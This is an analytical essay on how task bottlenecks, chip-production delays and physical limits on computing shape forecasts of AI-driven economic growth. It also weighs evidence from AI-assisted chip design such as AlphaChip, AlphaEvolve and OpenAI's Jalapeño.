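Suppose a clinic spends half its budget on reading scans and half on examining patients, and AI then makes reading scans 100 times cheaper. Let p₁ and p₂ be the prices of the two tasks, both 1 at first, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution. In the standard equation, treating one patient costs

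(½ p₁^(1 − σ) + ½ p₂^(1 − σ))^(1/(1 − σ))

With p₁ at 0.01 and σ at 0.5, the cost falls from 1 to (0.05 + 0.5)², or 0.30, so the same budget pays for 3.3 times as many patients. When σ is 1, the formula gives the geometric average of the two prices, 0.1.

| Elasticity | Patients treated on the same budget | Share of budget spent on examinations | Patients treated if scans were free |
|---|---|---|---|
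| 0.5 | 3.3 times as many | 91% | 4 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 50% | No limit |
| 2 | 50.5 times as many | 1% | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between scans and examinations is 2, extra scans can replace nearly all examinations. If it is 0.5, scans replace examinations poorly, so the clinic spends most of its money on examinations, and even free scans would only quadruple the number of patients.

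The economist William Baumol described this shift, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. As some tasks get cheaper, spending moves to those that have not improved, and further progress on the cheap ones matters less. Suppose the clinic gets 30% better at reading scans every year and 1% better at examinations. When each takes half the budget, the number of patients it can treat grows by about 15.5% a year. Once examinations take 91% of the budget, growth falls to 3.6%. With an elasticity of 2, spending moves towards reading scans instead, and growth rises towards 30%.

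The economist William Nordhaus calls this opposite case "cost euphoria". In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he looked for both effects in American spending on 89 kinds of consumer goods and services since 1929. The kinds whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This fits Baumol's account, but the effect slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year.

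Computers follow the same pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American business rose to about 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. If the recent investment in AI chips pays off, the share should rise again. A rise could mean that AI replaces other inputs more easily than earlier computers did, or that computers have taken over more tasks.

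### Steady growth with nearly complete automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model around this effect in 2017. Production requires many tasks, the elasticity between them is below 1, and machines gradually take over tasks from people. Let x be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If machines are plentiful and the workforce stays the same size, output grows at the rate

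x/(1 − σ)

In a model where machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output grows 4% a year. When the number of human tasks halves, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and only half as many tasks hold up production, so output can rise fourfold. Growth stays at 4% a year even after machines have taken over 99% of tasks. Automation could therefore continue for generations without growth accelerating. Growth can still explode in this model if AI takes over all tasks in both production and research.

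Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied similar equations to a research laboratory with a fixed budget. In the main example, σ is 0.5, machines do half of the tasks and a third of the budget goes on machines. The immediate effect on the pace of research would be as follows:

- If the machines became infinitely productive at their present tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast.
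- If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest needed equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, infinitely productive AI would make research 1.44 times as fast.
- If all the machines became infinitely productive and also took over a quarter of the human tasks, research would go 4 times as fast.
- If they took over 90% of the human tasks, research would go 225 times as fast.

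Taking over more tasks therefore matters more than doing a few of them extremely well. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human tasks, however good it is at them. Jones also points out that small accelerations have large effects over time. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards would rise nearly 50-fold in 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

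The elasticity of 0.5 comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who compared research teams in hundreds of fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, and 0.5 is a typical value. But the study measured the effect of changing the people on a team, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of improving machines, especially machines that can take over a colleague's whole job.

### Weak links in the whole economy

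Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue about bottlenecks often don't say how much growth a bottleneck would allow. Jones and Tonetti provide numbers. They call tasks that hold up production "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts two of Charles Jones's illustrations. In 1986 the failure of a single part destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

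In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. Research improves the machines, and output pays for the research. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They based this value on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and did not estimate it from past automation. Those studies include some cases in which machines took over tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be no higher than the elasticity they measure.

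They did estimate the speed of past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

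These estimates are fragile. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave a month before this draft, attributes only around half of past growth to automation. The estimates also depend heavily on the speed of automation. In the main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, but that figure falls to 0.1 if ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate.

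Jones and Tonetti illustrate how much weak links can limit output by imagining that AI does some tasks infinitely well. Software is about 2% of the economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work is a third of the economy, and infinitely productive AI in all of it would raise output by just under a fifth. But this calculation leaves the people who used to do cognitive work idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the same equation implies that output would rise by almost half, even without more machines.

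The model then projects growth under two assumptions about machines:

- If machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task.

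The slower projection looks the same for about 75 years whether AI eventually takes over every task or leaves 3% of them to people forever. After that, growth explodes if AI takes over every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep the 3%. The faster projection starts at about twice the growth rate that Jones and Tonetti use for the actual economy, so it is better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast from current conditions.

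A permanent bottleneck could still allow a long boom. Suppose the share of tasks that people do fell from today's 19% to 3%. With σ at 0.3 and enough machines, the remaining human labour would become 14 times as effective. If this took 20 years, it would add about 14 percentage points to annual growth before the boom ended.

### How fast automation has to advance

Davidson and colleagues, whose condition for explosive growth adds up feedback from software, hardware and the wider economy, find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The task equation gives a way to estimate the speed. As AI labour grows, the human tasks become a tighter bottleneck unless people can concentrate on fewer of them. Once AI does most tasks, its contribution holds steady only if

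x = (1 − σ) × (growth rate of AI labour − growth rate of human labour)

If x is lower, AI's contribution shrinks and the feedback weakens. To prevent this, the number of human tasks must fall by 29% with each doubling of AI labour when σ is 0.5, or by 38% when σ is 0.3.

The computing capacity of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months. If AI labour grew that fast and the number of people stayed constant, AI would have to take over 34% of the remaining human tasks each year with σ at 0.5, or 44% with σ at 0.3. Both figures are at least 20 times the rate that Jones and Tonetti found for American business. Better software would raise the required rate further. An explosion would too, because AI labour would then grow faster and faster.

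Jones and Tonetti's model needs much less speed for growth to explode eventually, because ordinary machines improve slowly. When human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, the threshold is roughly

0.5% + x/(1 − σ) > 3%

Here 0.5% is how fast people improve at their tasks, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. With σ at 0.3, x must exceed 1.75% a year. American business is at 1.7%, just below this threshold, so its growth would very slowly approach 19% a year. With σ at 0.5, the threshold would be 1.25%. Whether this model predicts an eventual explosion therefore depends on small differences in numbers that nobody knows precisely. Even for an economy above the threshold, the explosion could be decades away.

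AI research may be moving fast enough to meet the stricter requirement. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI did 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The remaining share fell by a quarter in five months, a rate of about 50% a year. But AI probably took over the easiest work first, and people still had to supervise it. Chan and colleagues add that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Work that depends on patients, buildings or factory equipment could change far more slowly than work at a software company.

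### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

An economy heading for explosive growth should show some signs of it beforehand. Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as the point at which growth exceeds 20% a year. In a simple model, a singularity requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 between labour and information capital (computers, software and similar assets). With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital becoming 10% more productive every year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive.

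Nordhaus proposed six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, keeps three of them and adds other indicators.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
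| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Dropped because the ratio could also fall |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for lack of regular data |

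Two of Stanford's 12 indicators show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of one. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were already rising before the AI boom. Stanford compares recent values with a trend that it holds flat after 2010, so an old trend that merely continues can count as strong evidence.

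Nordhaus estimated that a singularity was at least about a century away. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about that level. But this date assumes a steady trend, while the hypothesis is that the trend will accelerate. The tests are more useful for detecting a boom that has begun than for predicting when one will begin. Neutral results also fit Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, whatever its eventual outcome.

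### Whether the elasticity stays constant

Nordhaus sees no reason why the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour should stay constant, and notes that it seems to have risen in recent years. Most estimates are also based on machines that could not do most cognitive work. A company short of accountants could not solve the problem by buying more desks and calculators, but it might by buying AI that does accounting. A model that keeps the old elasticity will therefore tend to underestimate growth after automation.

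The elasticity of substitution between tasks is safer to hold constant. A robot that performs surgery perfectly can replace a surgeon, but it doesn't make surgery a substitute for nursing. Modellers can represent such a robot by adding surgery to the tasks machines can do, without changing the elasticity.

The right elasticity of substitution also depends on how broadly a model defines its tasks. A drug company can often replace one laboratory test with another, but a country can't replace food with medicine. Applying an elasticity from narrow tasks to the whole economy would overestimate growth, and applying an economy-wide elasticity to narrow tasks would underestimate it. Grouping also changes the result in Nordhaus's consumption data. Across all 89 categories, falling prices tended to go with a smaller share of spending, but the information-technology categories, taken together, gained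 share as their prices fell.

Bottlenecks can also exist at several levels at once. Benjamin Jones points out that slow tasks hold back research within each field, and that slow fields then hold back the economy. A model that includes only one level may overestimate growth even if it has the right elasticity for that level.

Given time, companies reorganise to need less of whatever is scarce. A clinic that can't hire more doctors this month could redesign its treatments over ten years so that each patient needs fewer examinations. This raises the long-run elasticity of substitution and favours faster growth. Jones and Tonetti model part of this process as new ways to do old tasks. For example, people first tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

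New technology also creates new work for people, which counteracts automation. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the research. If the new tasks are essential, they become weak links too. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines might automate new tasks faster than they appear.

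An error in σ matters more the closer σ is to 1. In Jones and Tonetti's example of infinitely productive cognitive work, output rises by half if σ is 0.5, more than triples if σ is 0.75, and has no limit if σ is 1. A modeller can therefore treat σ as constant with some confidence if it is well below 1 and the model lets AI take over new tasks. If σ is near 1, a small drift could change the forecast completely.

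Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The models on both sides nonetheless agree that if tasks are poor substitutes, doing a few of them extremely well has limited value, and growth can explode once AI does all the essential ones. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will not come until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects this to happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, about three times the rate in their faster projection.

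## Production delays and physical limits

If AI took over every task in research and production, human tasks would no longer hold back growth. But factories would still need time to make better hardware, which would limit the speed of each round of improvement, and physical limits on hardware would eventually stop the improvement.

### From a design to a working chip

A factory makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. Processing a wafer takes up to 1,400 steps, according to the electronics trade site EMSNow, and about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Assembly and testing can add another 4 to 8 weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. An advanced chip therefore takes about four to six months to make, even if the design is finished and a factory has room for it.

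Chip factories have had little spare capacity lately. In April, TSMC (2026) told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), from the American chip industry's trade association, gives a shorter average construction time of 18 to 24 months. Construction of TSMC's second factory in Arizona was complete by January, but TSMC (2026) still had to install the machines, which it planned to do during the year. It planned to start high-volume production in the second half of 2027, which was earlier than originally scheduled.

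A new manufacturing process takes longer still. TSMC (2026) estimates that developing its planned A14 process, building the capacity and reaching full production will take five to seven years. Construction and the build-up of production account for three to five of those years, leaving about two for development. Even if AI could do all of that development instantly, the process would still take three to five years. This calculation is rough because the stages can overlap.

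Ord puts the longest delay at decades, the time needed to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

Chipmakers work on several processes at once, so new ones arrive more often than these times suggest. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and plans to begin volume production of a later process, A14, in 2028. Overlapping projects keep the hardware trend steady, but they don't shorten the wait between an idea for a better process and the first chips made with it. An AI system that helps to invent a process gets no extra computing power from it until those chips arrive.

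### What better thinking could shorten

Much of the work before production is engineering that AI might do faster. TSMC estimates that customers need two to three years to prepare a product design for an advanced process. AI could speed up the design and simulation, but customers also make test chips, which have to go through the factory.

Bringing a new factory up to full production also takes time, because engineers have to find the causes of defects, change the process and check whether the next wafers are better. AI could find a cause in minutes, but if each check took 14 weeks, four successive corrections would still take more than a year. AI could also save time by finding several problems at once or testing a change before the wafer is finished. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that AI was helping to raise productivity in the company's factories, and gave gains of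 1% or 2% as an example.

The table shows how long each kind of improvement would take to produce a benefit if AI did the thinking instantly.

| What AI improves | Shortest wait | Where the benefit appears |
|---|---|---|
| Software around an existing model | Seconds | Chips already in use |
| Methods for training models | Months, for a large training run | Chips already in use |
| Chip designs for existing factories | 4 to 6 months | Newly made chips |
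| Manufacturing processes | 3 to 5 years | New or converted factories |
| Number of chip factories | 3 to 5 years | Total supply of chips |

Chipmakers can sometimes add capacity sooner by avoiding the wait for a new building. TSMC, for example, is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips. Spending more money helps less on its own. TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but most of the resulting capacity will arrive years later.

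The slowest of these feedback loops may also be the most likely to sustain themselves. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each loop would accelerate by itself if AI did all the work and people did nothing to slow it down: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Production has the highest odds because twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots, and better robots would add to this. But production also requires robots that can do all the physical work, which software research doesn't.

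AI could therefore speed up software progress for a year or two before its work on hardware had much effect. If the software feedback loop stalled in that time, overall progress might slow and then accelerate again when the new factories opened. A model with a single growth rate for effective compute can't produce this pattern.

### Generation time

Ord calls the time needed for one full round of improvement the generation time. Suppose computers do the research on better computers, as in Solomonoff's model, and each doubling of their speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third ½ year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years.

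Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. After 3.75 years, computers are 16 times as fast with or without this limit. At year four, their speed becomes infinite without the limit and reaches 32 times the original with it. From then on, speed under the limit grows as an ordinary exponential, 16-fold every year compared with the original 41%.

Ord proves that a technology improving in separate rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if it meets two conditions:

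- The generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
- The technology eventually exceeds every finite level.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail to meet the first condition. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first 83 take about five years, the first 12,367 take about ten, and the total grows without limit. Infinity then can't be reached in finite time, however large the improvement in each round. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, even adding the same fixed amount in every round is enough to reach infinity in finite time.

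Growth can still be superexponential when the generation time is fixed. Suppose each generation takes three months and the technology improves 2-fold, then 4-fold, 8-fold, 16-fold and so on. It improves about a thousandfold in the first year and 67-million-fold in the second. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the technology stays finite at every date. Because generation times matter so much, Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them.

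Human population is a historical example of accelerating growth subject to a production delay. By Forethought's figures, it doubled to 800 million over 660 years, and the next three doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population could never have followed the curve to that point, because a child needs well over a decade to become a parent.

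### How much a three-month delay matters

The continuous equations in most takeoff models have a generation time of zero, because each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In Li and colleagues' version of the standard research equation, AI does all the research, but an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, though growth is still superexponential if r is above 1.

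If the delay is three months and r is 1.39, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A 100-fold improvement would then grow to 10,000-fold about six months later, and to 100-million-fold about six months after that.

However, the acceleration takes a long time to begin. Without the delay, the equation reached infinity after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, the same starting pace, and research that at first relies on the AI available at the start, a numerical solution gives only about a tenfold improvement in that time. Progress slows at first because ideas get harder to find before the extra researchers arrive, and it takes about a year to return to its starting pace.

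Chan and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months has the same problem. The last of its nine doublings takes about two weeks, less time than a large training run takes. Progress could still be that fast if each training run brought several doublings, or if most improvements didn't require a new run.

Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements help immediately, such as an AI agent that can rewrite its own tools in seconds. Ord doubts that such short loops could sustain an explosion by themselves, because they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its tools without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of useful changes.

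### From a human pace to a machine pace

Ord expects that generation times can fall a long way but not to zero. If each round also improves the technology by about the same percentage, progress would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and the technology grows exponentially at the familiar pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
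4. The technology approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the third phase, a constant growth rate would again be a good assumption, but the rate would depend on the minimum generation time rather than the historical trend. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, however, growth in this phase would be linear.

A minimum generation time does not guarantee a manageable pace. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

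### The room left in present chips

Ord also distinguishes the limits that could end the third phase. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use that chip poorly. A lack of suitable training data could stop progress before either limit matters. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well below the highest level of intelligence possible in principle.

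For chips, energy efficiency is the easiest limit to estimate. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, studied CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's digital chips. They calculated the least energy that a chip could use for one operation by adding two costs:

- Switching transistors costs the energy per switch times the number of switches. They estimated that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches.
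- Charging the wires between transistors costs an amount that depends on the length and number of the wires and on the square of the voltage. Wires now probably use more energy than transistors do, and the energy needed to charge a given length at a given voltage barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

The researchers drew each quantity at random from its plausible range many times. Their central estimate of the limit, converted to 16-bit operations, was 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 managed about 1.4 × 10^12, so efficiency could still improve 207-fold, or by 7.7 doublings. They give a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU energy efficiency, and at that rate it would reach the limit in about 21 years. If efficiency has kept up this pace since 2023, just over one of those doublings has already happened.

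One standard deviation either way puts the estimate between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold, or roughly 14 to 27 years. At Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year, 7.7 doublings would take only 16 years. Improvements in manufacturing alone would take much longer. TSMC expects A14 to use 25% to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed. If every new process brought such a gain and arrived three years after the last, efficiency would double only every six or seven years, and the rest of the gain would have to come from chip design.

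Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the chip were free, only the electricity would cost money, and a dollar would buy only 11 times as much computing. If chips also became 207 times as energy-efficient, the electricity would cost about $15, and a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computing as it does with an H100. That increase is about 11 doublings, which would take about 28 years if computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years.

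*GATE*'s ceiling of 100,000 times today's operations per dollar applies only to the price of hardware. With present chip technology and flat electricity prices, electricity would account for nearly all the cost of computing long before hardware became that cheap.

### Landauer's limit

A new kind of chip could go beyond CMOS, but it would face a more basic limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

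E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this gives

1.38 × 10^(−23) × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules

Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^(−21) joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2. This does not affect their result, because they use a much wider range for the energy of a real switch.

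An H100 uses about 7 × 10^(−13) joules for one 16-bit operation, or 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But an operation erases more than one bit. Ho and colleagues' lowest figure of 30 switches for a 4-bit operation becomes 480 for a 16-bit one, since the number of switches grows with the square of the number of bits. If each switch erased one bit using the minimum energy, chips could become about 500,000 times as efficient as the H100, which would take 19 doublings.

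To store a bit reliably, a CMOS transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the thermodynamic minimum energy, and the wires need more. Cooling the chip lowers this minimum, but the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computers would avoid erasing it and recover most of the energy they used. Ho and colleagues left out reversible computers because they would require a substantial redesign of today's chips. If engineers made them practical, neither 7.7 nor 19 doublings would be a firm ceiling.

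### Energy supply

Total computing power can also grow if people supply more electricity. Suppose AI chips use 1% of the world's electricity. Using all of it would allow 100 times as much computing with the same type of chip, or about 6.6 doublings.

The computing capacity of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months. If their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the power they need doubles about every 1.2 years. At that pace, AI would use as much electricity as the world generates today after about eight years. If the world built no more power stations, computing capacity could then double only as fast as chip efficiency, every 2.7 years.

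The world can generate much more electricity than it does now. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 50,000 times as much power as the world's power stations produce on average. Capturing all of it would be absurd, but the ratio limits growth in electricity generation from sunlight on Earth to about 16 doublings.

New power supplies also take years to build. When Wei asked cloud companies in January whether they would have enough electricity, they said they had started working on it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Companies that didn't foresee a takeoff wouldn't have this head start.

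| Limit | Room for growth | Doublings | Time at today's pace | Time at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of present chip technology | 207-fold | 7.7 | 21 years | 2.1 years |
| Landauer's limit, 480 bits erased per operation | 500,000-fold | 19 | 51 years | 5 years |
| Today's electricity supply, if AI now uses 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 | 8 years | 10 months |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 5-million-fold | 22 | 27 years | 2.7 years |

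The last column leaves out production delays. At ten times today's pace, chip efficiency would double every 14 weeks, about as long as the fastest advanced factories take to process a wafer. Either each new batch of chips would have to more than double efficiency, or the delays would keep the pace below tenfold. AI could exhaust the efficiency gains still possible with present chips much sooner than people would, but probably not in two years.

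### Approaching a ceiling

Progress usually slows down before it reaches a ceiling, but how early is uncertain. Ord suggests a standard equation for growth that levels off:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling, and the growth rate is k(1 − A/K). If K is 207 times the starting level, then after half of the doublings needed to reach it, the technology has improved about 14-fold and is at only 7% of the ceiling. Its growth rate is still 93% of k, so a forecaster would see almost no sign of the limit. In *GATE*, each tenfold improvement slows progress by an equal amount. With the same ceiling, a given amount of research would produce half as much growth at the halfway point as at the start.

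As a technology nears its limit, r falls below 1, so progress stops accelerating before it ends. Forethought lowered its estimate of r for chip technology from about 6 to 4 because the easier ideas will run out, and considered lowering it further because many experts think present chips are close to their limits. It still expected r to stay well above 1 for now.

Physical limits on chips' energy efficiency mean that a constant hardware trend can't continue indefinitely, even if AI never does any research. If human researchers alone kept doubling efficiency every 2.7 years, chips would reach the central estimate of the CMOS limit in about 2044. If the trend continued until 2100, a 16-bit operation would use less energy than Landauer's limit requires for erasing a single bit.

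## How far AI has already moved the hardware trend

Models in which AI can affect hardware progress predict that operations per dollar will grow faster once AI does part of the research behind new chips. AI already does some of that research, so we can start to check the prediction.

Faster growth in operations per dollar, or less time between chip generations, would be direct evidence that the hardware trend has sped up. We would also need a reason to credit AI's work, because bigger research budgets or lower profit margins could have the same effect. Cases where AI helped design a particular chip come closest to this standard. Chip prices are less direct evidence, because demand for AI can change them even if people do all the research. Progress in AI models is the weakest evidence about hardware, since better software and more spending can produce it with the same kind of chips.

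### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google's work on chip layout has the longest record. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* for placing the large blocks of a chip. The system, later named AlphaChip, places the blocks one at a time and receives a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. By practising on many layouts, it learns to place blocks on new ones. Google reported that the system finished in less than six hours a job that took engineers months, and that its layouts were at least comparable to theirs in power use, speed and area.

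In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego rebuilt Google's chip-layout method and tested it on public designs. Human engineers and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, beat it in most comparisons. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the method on earlier layouts and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and published an addendum to it in 2024.

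The dispute is mainly about whether AlphaChip beats the best alternative software, not how much it has improved Google's own chips. Google has published figures on its effect for three generations of the TPU, the AI chip the company designs for itself. AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in the engineers' layouts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter. Even if a chip spent all its energy on wires and AlphaChip shortened every wire by 6.2%, energy efficiency would rise by only about 7%.

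AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on code. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the best ones. It had three results that bear on computing:

- It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the new version in a future TPU. Google's paper adds that ordinary design software found the same saving at a later step.
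- It found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.
- It made an important kernel, a small program that does a chip's core calculations, 23% faster on average. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

The last two results raise effective compute, but they don't change how much hardware a dollar buys. Only the circuit result could have affected the hardware trend, and Google would probably have made that saving without AlphaEvolve.

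### Tools for the rest of the industry

Most chip designers get AI through commercial design software. Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest suppliers, sell tools that try a huge number of settings to find a faster or smaller version of a design. Samsung reported that the Synopsys tool gave 12% more performance, 25% less power use and 5% less area on its 2-nanometre process. By early 2023, Synopsys had counted 100 designs that customers had made with its tool and sent to factories. The gain depends on how thoroughly engineers had already tuned the design, so part of it may be engineering time saved.

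*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a DeepLearning.AI article based on a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, describes five stages of chip design at which the company uses AI. Nvidia must redesign 2,500 to 3,000 small reusable blocks for each new manufacturing process. In 2022 Dally said that this had taken about ten people most of a year, and that an AI system on a few GPUs could do most of it in days. Designing a whole GPU automatically is still a distant goal.

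Newer companies promise larger time savings. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* (2026) describes a system that writes a chip's logic, tests it and corrects the faults. Cognichip, which sells the system, claims that it reduces months of work to days.

Language models have been able to help design real chips for some time. Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering designed a small chip in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 and had a factory make it. This showed that AI-written designs can work, but the chip was far simpler than an AI accelerator.

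### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most prominent case of 2026 is OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which does inference (running finished models). OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chipmaker Broadcom had taken nine months to get Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, says this is half the typical time. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, instead count from the first hiring for the team and get about 16 months to tape-out.

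OpenAI attributed the speed to close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's experience, and help from its own models. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, noted at the time that the companies disclosed few details. OpenAI later said in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI had explored different ways to build the chip, shortened the cycle of testing and correction, and improved the arithmetic circuits to fit more computing power on the chip. In November OpenAI reported that its models had also improved processor designs based on RISC-V, an open standard, and that it was applying the same approach to AMD hardware.

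SemiAnalysis visited OpenAI's laboratories and ran its own public benchmark, InferenceX, on working Jalapeño silicon. On three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as the systems it was compared with. These figures use each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Jalapeño's peak speed on 4-bit numbers is slightly below that of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra.

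Jalapeño's 1.9-fold advantage over the GB200 is about what the existing trend would predict. Nvidia's GB200 systems reached customers around the start of 2025, and OpenAI plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026. If energy efficiency grows by 40% a year, it improves 1.96-fold in two years. The comparison is rough because the 40% is for theoretical operations per watt, while the benchmark measures useful output. AI may have helped a new team catch up with the industry quickly, but the result is not evidence that the industry's pace has changed.

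One short design cycle also doesn't make the trend faster. Even if AI accounted for all nine months saved, a chip that arrives nine months early puts its buyers about 29% ahead at 40% growth a year. If the next chip takes as long as usual, the lead stays at 29%. The trend speeds up only if later generations also arrive sooner or bring larger gains. OpenAI is developing a second generation and planning a third, and the intervals between generations will be better evidence than the first nine months.

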